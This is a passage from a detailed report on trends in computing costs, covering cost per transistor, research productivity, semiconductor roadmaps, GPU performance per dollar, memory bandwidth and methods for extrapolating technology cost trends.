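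| Estimate | Nodes compared | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, in Flamm | 130 nm (2002) to 14 nm (2014) | −89% |
| Shah, in Or-Bach | 28 nm onward | flat |
| Live in the Future | 28 nm (2011) to 3 nm (2022) | −65% |
| Live in the Future | 3 nm (2022) to 2 nm (2025) | +22% |
| Bajarin | 5 nm to A16, the node after 2 nm | about +100% |

The estimates conflict largely because they count different things. Live in the Future's numbers equal the price of a wafer divided by the number of transistors that would fit on it at maximum density, as if every chip worked and used all its space. At 5 nanometres this gives $1.32 per billion transistors. Bajarin's figure is $5.40 because it accounts for large chips losing more to defects and not reaching maximum density. His model is proprietary, and he is more confident in its direction than in its levels. Even the most favourable of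 these series shows costs falling only 9% a year from 2011 to 2022, half the rate of the previous seven years.

Whether transistors get cheaper at 2 nanometres depends largely on the price of a wafer, which is disputed. Design & Reuse puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre one at $30,000 or more, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts the gain in density at 15%. On those figures, each transistor becomes about 30% more expensive. PhoneArena reported an increase of only 10 to 20% per wafer, which would keep the cost per transistor within about 4% of its 3-nanometre level. These wafer prices are what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC charges, so they include its profit. Some of the increase may reflect weak competition and heavy demand for AI chips, and that part could reverse.

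The causes of rising costs will be harder to undo. Bajarin estimates that a factory able to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month cost about $16 billion at the 5-nanometre node and costs $28 to $30 billion now. Manufacturers used to reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment at the next node, but new transistor designs have made much of it obsolete.

### The research behind each doubling

Keeping the doubling going has also taken more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain. For Moore's law, they use a constant growth rate of 35% a year, the continuously compounded equivalent of doubling every two years. To count researchers, they divide the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average income of male college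 graduates. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Effort had to double about every ten years to sustain the pace. The factor depends heavily on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues get 8 if they weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and 352 if they apply that method to Intel and AMD alone. Any slowdown in Moore's law would make the decline in productivity larger.

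In September 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues attacked the case study on two grounds in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. First, the result depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If it adds a fixed number of transistors instead, the same data show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold. Second, a few adjustments can reverse the result. Guzey and colleagues start from the lower estimate, an eightfold fall in research productivity. They halve that factor on the supposition that semiconductor research has spread to other products, such as solar cells, divide it by four in case the best engineers have left for software, and halve it again in case older firms have become more bureaucratic. Research productivity then doubles.

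Guzey and colleagues offer this as a robustness test and say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed really stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues replied that they study exponential growth directly because ideas have no natural unit. They also asked whether anyone believes that the same number of equally able researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005. Their wage adjustment is meant to account for declining talent, because less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay tracks ability so closely, since Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned only 22% more than the average male graduate in 1976.

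Bloom and colleagues have the stronger argument for anyone extrapolating the price of computing, because the forecast depends on exponential growth and the practical question is how much that growth costs. Each doubling still requires more money, even if the reason is that talented people have left or firms have become sluggish. The adjustments for unrelated research weaken their case more, since that money was never spent on Moore's law, but only the first adjustment is based on data, and it still leaves an eightfold rise. If SemiAnalysis is right that huge research programmes now produce small gains, the trend has since become even more expensive.

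### A law that was also a plan

The regular two-year rhythm depended on coordination between companies as well as research money, and Moore's forecast gave them a common date to aim for. A new node needs new lithography machines (which print the patterns on the wafer), materials, factory equipment and design software. These come from different companies and must all be ready at about the same time. A supplier that finishes early has no customers until the others are ready, and one that finishes late delays everyone else.

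The coordination became formal in the early 1990s, when SEMATECH, a consortium of US chipmakers, sponsored an industry roadmap meant to speed up the arrival of new nodes. By the middle of the decade, chipmakers had made the switch to two-year generations that Moore later described. The roadmap grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered the global supply chain. Flamm, who once worked for SEMATECH as a consultant, credits this planning with a faster pace for over a decade. Competition probably explains some of the acceleration too, since Intel trailed the memory makers by three years in 1991 and had caught up by 1997.

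Demand helped keep the plan on schedule. The computer industry was the chipmakers' largest market, and cheaper computers lowered the cost of designing the next chips. Intel built its marketing around the two-year cycle, with a new node one year and a new processor design the next.

A shared target can speed up work on a node only if the node is feasible. Intel's two-year cycle ended with its 14-nanometre node in 2014, and its next node took about five years. The last official edition of the international roadmap had come out, incomplete, in 2012, and Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then. In a successor roadmap, the projected date for lines and spaces 8 nanometres wide has slipped from 2028 to 2033. The smooth historical curve is weaker evidence for a forecaster than it looks, because it comes from decades in which companies chose a pace and could afford to meet it.

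### The next ten to twenty years

The newest node is selling well despite its price. According to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, TSMC is making 2-nanometre chips in volume at two sites in Taiwan in 2026 and aims for first-year output about 45% above that of its 3-nanometre node. Estimates of year-end capacity range from 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. Bajarin says the industry can carry on because AI is the first market large enough to absorb rising costs per transistor.

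Imec's 2026 roadmap extends to 2038. The table takes its dates and dimensions from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring gates, and cell height is the height of the standard blocks designers use to build logic. Their product is commonly used to approximate the area a piece of logic takes up. The last column compares the inverse of that product, a rough measure of logic density, with today's value.

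| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

If imec's dates hold, density will rise about 3.2-fold in 12 years, a doubling roughly every seven years. Moore's two-year rate would give a 64-fold increase over the same period.

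Gate pitch barely changes after 2030, so most of the gain has to come from shorter cells. Logic circuits pair two types of transistor, which now sit side by side. From A7 on, imec expects manufacturers to stack them in a design called CFET. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* cites Intel experiments in which stacking shrank logic by 30 to 50%, which is at most one doubling. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* expects the design to last until at least A3, but imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* acknowledges industry concern about how far it can extend. Channels a few atoms thick might come next. Wccftech describes an imec roadmap that runs into the 2040s, though plans that distant are more like research agendas than schedules.

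Several physical limits apply to any transistor design. Leakage still depends on temperature, so voltage has little room to fall, and every extra layer of transistors adds heat over the same area. Wires are also a long-standing problem. Dennard and colleagues calculated in 1974 that shrinking a wire along with everything else does not speed up the signal in it. The memory built into processors has nearly stopped shrinking too. The 2-nanometre generation improves its density by less than 20%, after years of almost no progress, so a chip with a lot of this memory will gain less than the table suggests.

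If density rises 3.2-fold by 2038, transistors will get cheaper only if the cost of processing a given area of silicon rises by less than about 10% a year. Intel's cost rose about 8% a year between 2002 and 2014. At that rate, transistors would get about 2% cheaper each year, compared with 20 to 30% in the decades when forecasters came to rely on the trend. The wafer prices that Live in the Future collected rose about 13% a year from 2020 to 2025, and if that continued, each transistor would cost more in 2038 than it does now.

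## Computing performance per dollar

Performance per dollar can keep rising after transistors stop getting cheaper, as long as designers get more calculations out of each one. Careful studies of the last 20 years disagree about how fast it has risen, with estimates ranging from almost no progress to a doubling in under two years. Most of the disagreement comes from choices about what work to count, which price to use and how much weight to give each machine.

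### From hand calculation to microprocessors

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus built a data series on computing that starts with arithmetic on paper. His unit is the computing power of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He collected data on 253 devices and rated each one in multiples of that unit.

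Nordhaus linked several tests together because no single one suits both an adding machine from the 1890s and a personal computer from 2006. For devices built before about 1944, he relied mainly on the time they took to add. For early computers, he used formulas that combined the speed of arithmetic with memory and the length of the numbers handled. For later ones, he used benchmarks, standard sets of programs that perform tasks such as compressing files or playing chess. To calculate each machine's cost, he counted 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs.

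Small errors could accumulate along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague timed a Dell computer doing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Based on those times, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. The chained index gave 410 billion, which is very close for a comparison across 150 years.

Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation. Relative to wages, which are the better comparison for forecasts of automation, it fell by a factor of 73 trillion, because real hourly wages rose about tenfold over the same period.

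Nordhaus gives his rates as changes in the natural logarithm of the price. The table converts them to yearly gains in performance per dollar.

| Period | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

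Almost all of the improvement in performance per dollar came after the Second World War. The trend before 1945 is too weak to distinguish from zero, and a statistical test dates the change in trend to 1944, although nearby years fit almost as well. Engineers were then moving from mechanical parts and relays to vacuum tubes. The transistor was invented in 1947 and the integrated circuit more than a decade later, so performance per dollar was already doubling every year and a half before integrated circuits existed.

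The trend started early and has already lasted through several technologies, which supports the argument that computing could keep getting cheaper after Moore's law ends. But the pace varied a lot, even while chips improved steadily. From 1975 to 1985, performance per dollar took over three years to double, while the number of components on a chip doubled in less than two. Nordhaus could not explain this slow period.

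Nordhaus also found that measured growth depends on the benchmark. Between 1992 and 2002, his index of performance per dollar rose 86% a year, while a test based on ordinary office software showed a rise of 68% a year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies performance per dollar by nearly 500 and the second by about 180.

Nordhaus's measure of the price of computing power fell about 40% a year after 1969, while the US government's official price index for computers fell roughly 20% a year. They differ partly because a computer's price covers much more than its ability to calculate. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel processor. The rest of the price covered disks, ports, software and assembly, which were not getting cheaper as fast.

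### General-purpose processors since 2000

Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It matches benchmark scores for CPUs, most of them in servers, with the prices of the chips. Its percentages are changes in the base-10 logarithm, so a stated decline of 1.4% a year means that performance per dollar rose 3.3% a year.

After this conversion, the average across their benchmarks rose 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015, and 3.3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The doubling time rose from 1.5 years to 3.4 and then to about 21. In these figures, the growth rate more than halved after 2005, although Coyle and Hampton say in their summary that the slowdown began in the mid-2010s and not earlier.

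Results in the last period varied widely around the average. Performance per dollar still rose about 12% a year on integer (whole-number) tasks when many ran at once. On floating-point tasks run one at a time, the cost of a given amount of computing rose 15% a year. The extra cores in newer processors help only when many tasks run at once. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing, and shortages during the pandemic, may also have raised prices.

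Economists have argued about whether the decline in chip prices really slowed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' index for microprocessors fell about 50% a year in the late 1990s but only 3% a year between 2011 and 2015. According to *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*, the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel blamed the bureau's method for the apparent slowdown. The bureau tracked the listed price of each product and treated each new chip as a separate item. If a company never cut its prices but each year released a chip 30% faster than the last at the same price, buyers would get 30% more performance for their money every year, but the index would stay flat.

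Flamm tried to avoid the problem with a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how much clock rate, memory, number of cores and other features contribute to a chip's price. He too found a marked slowdown. He also examined a study that found Intel's quality-adjusted prices still falling at the old rate, and concluded that the study had probably left out features that affect the price.

Coyle and Hampton's results suggest that each side was partly right. Their index compares old and new chips by performance, so the objection to the official method does not apply to it. The official index for semiconductor devices implies a gain of only about 5% a year from 2005 to 2015. The performance-based index improved far faster over that period, so official figures understated progress. But it also slowed sharply, and after 2015 the difference between the two indexes was no longer statistically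 significant.

### GPUs

GPUs improved faster than CPUs, but how much faster depends on the sample. Early estimates of the doubling time of GPU performance per dollar ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. One estimate of 1.8 years was based on nine data points. To resolve the disagreement, Epoch AI analyzed its dataset of 470 GPU models in 2022, most of which were unrelated to AI. It estimated a doubling time of 2.46 years for the whole dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning, and 2.95 years for the models with the best performance per dollar in each month.

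The faster rate for machine-learning GPUs may reflect changes in what laboratories bought more than improvements in the chips. Epoch AI thought it likely that laboratories bought middling GPUs in the early years and the best ones later, in which case their purchases would have improved faster than the hardware did. The group also contained so few GPU models that the interval for its doubling time was wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and included the overall rate.

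Coyle and Hampton used the same GPU data but allowed the trend to change in 2015. They found that performance per dollar rose 39% a year before then and 21% a year afterward, a slowdown that a single doubling time of 2.46 years does not show. They also combined GPUs with CPUs, which required guessing each one's share of computing. With the same chips and prices, the combined index for 2015 to 2022 rises about 4% a year if GPUs are assumed to reach 5% of total computing by the end of the period, and about 21% a year if they are assumed to reach half.

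Del Sozzo and Fleming studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the kind that does most AI work, from 2007 to 2025. For 16-bit arithmetic, performance per dollar rose 40.8% a year, doubling every 2.0 years. For 32-bit arithmetic, it rose 31.3% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Launch prices rose by nearly 15% a year, which offset part of the gain in speed. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for these chips, so the per-dollar rates cover only the 68 of 102 models for which the researchers found a price.

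The 16-bit rate is well above the 30% Epoch AI found earlier, partly because the two studies treated Tensor Cores differently. Nvidia introduced these circuits in 2017 to multiply small grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in AI models. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation Tensor Core does 64 of each. Epoch AI tracked the two kinds of core separately. Del Sozzo and Fleming combined them into one trend and used whichever was faster, reasoning that they compete for space on the same chip.

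A single trend line better describes what buyers could get, but it treats a one-time gain as part of a steady rate. Tensor Cores and the earlier switch to 16-bit circuits together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold, which averages about 14% a year over 18 years. A forecaster who extends the 40.8% trend assumes that a comparable gain will happen again.

### What buyers actually bought

A chip that nobody buys counts as much as a bestseller in most of these studies. In 2026, Epoch AI published a series that weights chips by sales instead. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them:

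performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one.

On this measure, performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%. If an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before 2025, scores 1.0 at its 2025 price, the sales-weighted average for the last quarter of 2025 is about 2.3. An unweighted average of the six categories of chip sold that quarter would be about 3.0, because some of the chips with the best value had small sales.

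Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers kept ordering H100s at almost the same price. It then jumped to about 100% a year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Trade rules also lowered the average. In 2024, Nvidia sold large numbers of the H20, a weaker chip made for export to China. The H20 gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and without it the average for the second quarter of 2024 would have been about 8% higher.

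The 49% annual growth rate therefore comes from fitting a line to one plateau and one jump. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise, or about 40% a year. The confidence interval reflects how 12 quarters scatter around the line, and those quarters include just one full change of generation. Even if the interval is accurate, it is wide. Over ten years, 36% annual growth multiplies performance per dollar by 22, while 66% multiplies it by 159.

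| Estimate | Years | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best value each month, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, all GPUs, 32-bit | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and Fleming, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
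| Del Sozzo and Fleming, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, weighted by sales, adjusted for bits | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The last two rows are the most relevant to an AI company's costs because they describe the chips such companies buy and the arithmetic their models use. The older estimates give a lot of weight to gaming cards and to 32-bit calculations that AI developers now mostly avoid.

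### One comparison, several answers

Nvidia launched the P100 in 2016 and began selling the GB300 in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing performance. Performance per dollar therefore doubled every 1.7 years over those nine years.

The estimated gain in performance per dollar depends most on number precision. Del Sozzo and Fleming list the P100 at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B300, which is essentially the GB300's GPU without its companion CPU, does 2,250 trillion at 16 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Comparing 16-bit speeds at the GB300's price gives a gain of about 21 times per dollar. Comparing each chip's fastest format, which counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, gives about 130 times. Epoch AI's adjustment for bits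 gives a gain between these two.

Some buyers get less performance from newer chips. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but AI does not, and Nvidia has shifted chip space from 64-bit arithmetic to other circuits. Its H100 generation reached 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, while the newer B300 does fewer than 2 trillion.

Nvidia's favourite comparison, known as "Huang's law" after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the rise in AI performance at 1,000-fold over the eight years to 2024. It compares 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on a Blackwell chip. It also counts sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero. The switch to 4-bit operations accounts for a factor of about four and sparsity for another two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold per chip. The price per chip also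 rose, so the gain in performance per dollar was smaller.

Inflation has a smaller effect. Assuming prices in general rose about 3% a year, the GB300 costs about seven times as much as the P100 before adjusting for inflation, and the gain per dollar is 28 times instead of 37. Our World in Data debated how to adjust its AI data for inflation and chose the US consumer price index, which reflects what else the money could have bought. No index tracks the price of AI equipment as a whole.

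Performance per dollar depends partly on the seller's margin, because a chip's price includes profit. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, a seller who keeps 60% of the price as margin charges $25,000, and one who keeps 75% charges $40,000. If Nvidia's margin had risen from 60% to 75% between the two chips, the same technology sold at the old margin would have given 59 times the performance per dollar instead of 37.

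Google avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI values them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and on that basis the TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, equivalent to more than two years of progress at 49% a year. Outside customers get less per dollar because Google adds its own margin when it rents the chips out. Competition could also reduce Nvidia's margin. Del Sozzo and Fleming found that AMD's best GPU of 2025 had 12% higher peak 16-bit performance than Nvidia's, but Nvidia's software is still ahead, which makes switching unattractive.

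| P100 (2016) to GB300 (2025) | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for bits, 2025 dollars | 37× | 1.7 years |
| The same, without adjusting for inflation | 28× | 1.9 years |
| The same, if the margin had stayed at 60% instead of rising to 75% | 59× | 1.5 years |
| 16-bit operations only, 2025 dollars | 21× | 2.0 years |
| Fastest format on each chip, 2025 dollars | 130× | 1.3 years |
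| Memory bandwidth, 2025 dollars | 1.9× | 9.6 years |

### Peak speed and memory bandwidth

The last row of the table is so low because chips' arithmetic speed has increased much more than their memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. The P100 could move 732 gigabytes a second and the B300 can move 7,700, which is 10.5 times as much, but the B300's higher price nearly cancels out the gain.

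GPU trends usually use peak speeds from the manufacturer's data sheet rather than the speeds that software achieves. Del Sozzo and Fleming point out that Nvidia calculates its peaks at a clock rate that the chip can hold only for short periods before it gets too hot. Chips also spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If a new GPU has twice the peak speed but software achieves 40% of the peak instead of 50%, the useful speed rises by only 60%. Nordhaus mostly used tests of real programs, as did Coyle and Hampton, so a chart that joins their figures to GPU data switches from achieved speed to peak speed partway along.

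The gap between peak and actual speed can be very large when a chip runs a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and do about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. A B300 needs 18 milliseconds to read the weights and, at peak speed, only 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. A single user can therefore get at most about 55 tokens a second, and serving only that user leaves the arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time.

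Companies reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once and uses them for everyone's next token. On a B300, about 290 users would have to share each reading before arithmetic became the limit, compared with 26 on a P100. Sharing is limited because the chip must also read separate stored data for each conversation, and users may have to wait while the company assembles a large group. Training wastes less because it can process thousands of tokens with each reading of the weights.

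The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened for as long as Nvidia has made data-centre GPUs. Del Sozzo and Fleming found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth grew 22.6% a year, doubling every 3.4 years. Memory capacity doubled every 3.3 years. Bandwidth per dollar rose only 7.8% a year, doubling every nine years. Over a decade, the arithmetic a dollar buys grows about 31-fold, while the bandwidth it buys only about doubles.

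Most uses of AI fall between these extremes, and developers can move them towards the better one. For example, storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lets the same memory bandwidth deliver four times as many weights per second. But a forecaster who applies the 41% or 49% trend to the cost of running models assumes that developers will keep finding ways around the memory limit.

Electricity has become a smaller share of the cost of computing. Performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar, because GPUs' power use has grown more slowly than their prices. Nvidia's B300 GPU draws about 1,100 watts. Running one all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost just under $1,000, not counting cooling, while top GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

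### Scarcity and prices in 2026

Memory prices have recently risen. Del Sozzo and Fleming attribute this to a shortage of memory chips in 2026, caused by demand from AI data centres, and say the shortage could slow AI development. Every AI GPU needs a lot of this memory, so the shortage raises the cost of making one.

Purchase-price trends are slow to show such a change. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. It also uses a single price for each chip's whole time on sale, except for the H100, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. If a supplier raised the price of an existing chip in 2026, the same method would not show the increase.

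Rental prices can respond sooner, since a chip's owner can charge as much as renters will pay. The purchase price of a $26,000 H100 that runs continuously for four years works out to 74 cents an hour, before interest, power and the rest of the server. When chips are scarce, rents can rise well above that even as new models improve. Competition can lower rents without any change in hardware. Coyle and Hampton found that the quality-adjusted price of renting Amazon's cloud computers in the UK fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market.

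Past shortages and disputes suggest that the decline in memory prices can slow for years and then recover. According to Flamm's figures, DRAM prices fell about 45% a year in the late 1970s. The decline slowed to 25% a year in the late 1980s and 17% in the early 1990s, during a series of international trade disputes, then sped up to 46% a year in the second half of the 1990s.

How much a temporary price rise matters depends on how fast performance per dollar is improving. If memory makes up a fifth of a GPU's price and doubles in cost, the GPU becomes 20% more expensive. When performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, better chips make up for that in under six months. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, where a dollar buys only 7.8% more each year, it takes almost two and a half years.

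## How far a technology trend can be extrapolated

A forecaster who knows exactly how fast computing got cheaper in the past can still be badly wrong about the next ten years. One way to measure the error is to extend the trend from a past date, using only the data available then, and compare the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer, in *How predictable is technological progress?*

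### How forecast errors grow

Their model follows the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, so that a constant percentage fall becomes a constant yearly step. Each year y changes by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Farmer and Lafond modelled the log of cost as a random walk with drift, in which shocks have a permanent effect. Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the log of cost, which treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. If a shortage leaves memory 20% more expensive than expected, the random-walk forecast starts from the higher price and does not assume that the price will return to the old trend. Farmer and Lafond found that this method gave better forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

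To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the last m years and repeat it τ times. The expected squared error in log cost is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ term grows because new shocks keep accumulating. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year but that a longer record makes smaller. For a ten-year forecast, the part in brackets is 30 with five yearly changes to go on and 12.7 with 37, and it never drops below 10 however long the record. With three years of data, about the length of Epoch AI's sales-weighted series for AI chips, it is 43.

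Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to be in the same direction, and once the model allowed for this, it matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

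| Technology | Change in cost per year | Time to halve | Size of yearly shocks (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years | 0.32 |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
| DRAM | −36% | 1.5 years | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | −10% | 6.9 years | 0.15 |
| Beer (Japan) | −3% | 23 years | 0.05 |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | none | 0.22 |

Computing hardware improved several times faster than most of the other technologies, but less steadily. Across the data, technologies whose costs fall faster also tend to have larger cost shocks.

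The transistor record covers 38 years. Based on its drift and shocks, and allowing for shocks that persist, the central forecast is that cost will fall about 150-fold over the following decade, with a 95% range of about 15-fold to 1,500-fold.

Transistor costs have since left that range. Live in the Future estimates that they fell 65% between 2011 and 2022, which is less than threefold, and this is one of the more favourable estimates for recent years. The two measures of cost differ slightly, but the shortfall is very large. The formula allows for random shocks and a slightly misjudged drift, but it assumes that the drift stays constant, and the drift in transistor costs changed.

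Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but answer that their data include several breaks and the forecasts still did well overall. That is a fair defence of the method across many technologies, but little help to someone who depends on one of them. The sample also makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because the full record showed no clear improvement, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

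### Wright's law

Nothing in a random walk explains why the calendar should make things cheaper. In 1936 Theodore Wright, studying aircraft production, proposed that cost depends on experience instead. Wright's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^ω

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated ω, the exponent relating cost to cumulative production, at −0.85 for transistors and −0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling of cumulative production came with a 44% fall in cost for transistors and a 23% fall for solar modules.

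Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules for forecasting costs across 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best. The rule that cost falls exponentially with time (which this literature also calls Moore's law, whatever the technology) was nearly as accurate, and the gap appeared mainly at long horizons. A rule based on yearly output alone did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of production. One rule that combined time and experience fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they left it out of the final comparison. The size of the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

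The two leading rules, Wright's law and the time-based rule, give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If the log of cumulative production rises by r a year, Wright's law predicts that the log of cost changes by ω × r a year. This is a constant yearly change, which the time-based rule also predicts. For transistors, the log of cumulative production rose 0.582 a year and ω was −0.849, so Wright's law predicts a change in log cost of −0.494 a year. The measured change was −0.498. Adding up production over many years also smooths out booms and slumps, so cumulative production can look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale even when yearly output does not.

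In tests on 51 products, Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

The rules give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production of transistors grew at half its historical logarithmic rate (34% a year instead of 79%), the time-based rule would still forecast a 150-fold fall in cost over ten years, but Wright's law would forecast a 12-fold fall.

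The Second World War provides a rare test of whether costs fall with experience or with time, because the US military ordered weapons according to need and then cut its orders. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the next spring, while the hours of work per vehicle kept falling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, gathered data on hundreds of wartime products and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time. Wartime orders also avoided a problem in most studies of Wright's law, that lower prices raise sales just as higher sales lower prices. An even split in the transistor example would give about a 42-fold fall, though the wartime products varied widely and none was a chip.

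Someone applying Wright's law also has to decide whose production counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) show in *The structure of technological learning* that cost forecasts for machines that make hydrogen differ widely depending on whether they assume that makers of different designs, or in different regions, learn from each other. The same choice affects forecasts for AI chips. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles five times for AI chips but once for all chips. The cost of AI chips then falls by 67% if only AI chips count, and by 20% if all chips do.

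AI forecasts have the same ambiguity between time and inputs. The task lengths that METR measures grew at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that compute may not keep growing at that rate through 2030. If it slows, forecasts based on the date will diverge from forecasts based on compute, as the two cost rules do.

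### Trends against experts, and trends that ended

The best argument for extrapolating is that expert forecasts, the usual alternative, have a poor record. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident, because outcomes fall outside the ranges they give too often.

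*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* tests both approaches on six energy technologies, using earlier forecasts of their 2019 costs. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both approaches were too pessimistic about nearly all six. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers' warning that results for a few related technologies, over ten years at most, cannot show that models usually outperform experts.

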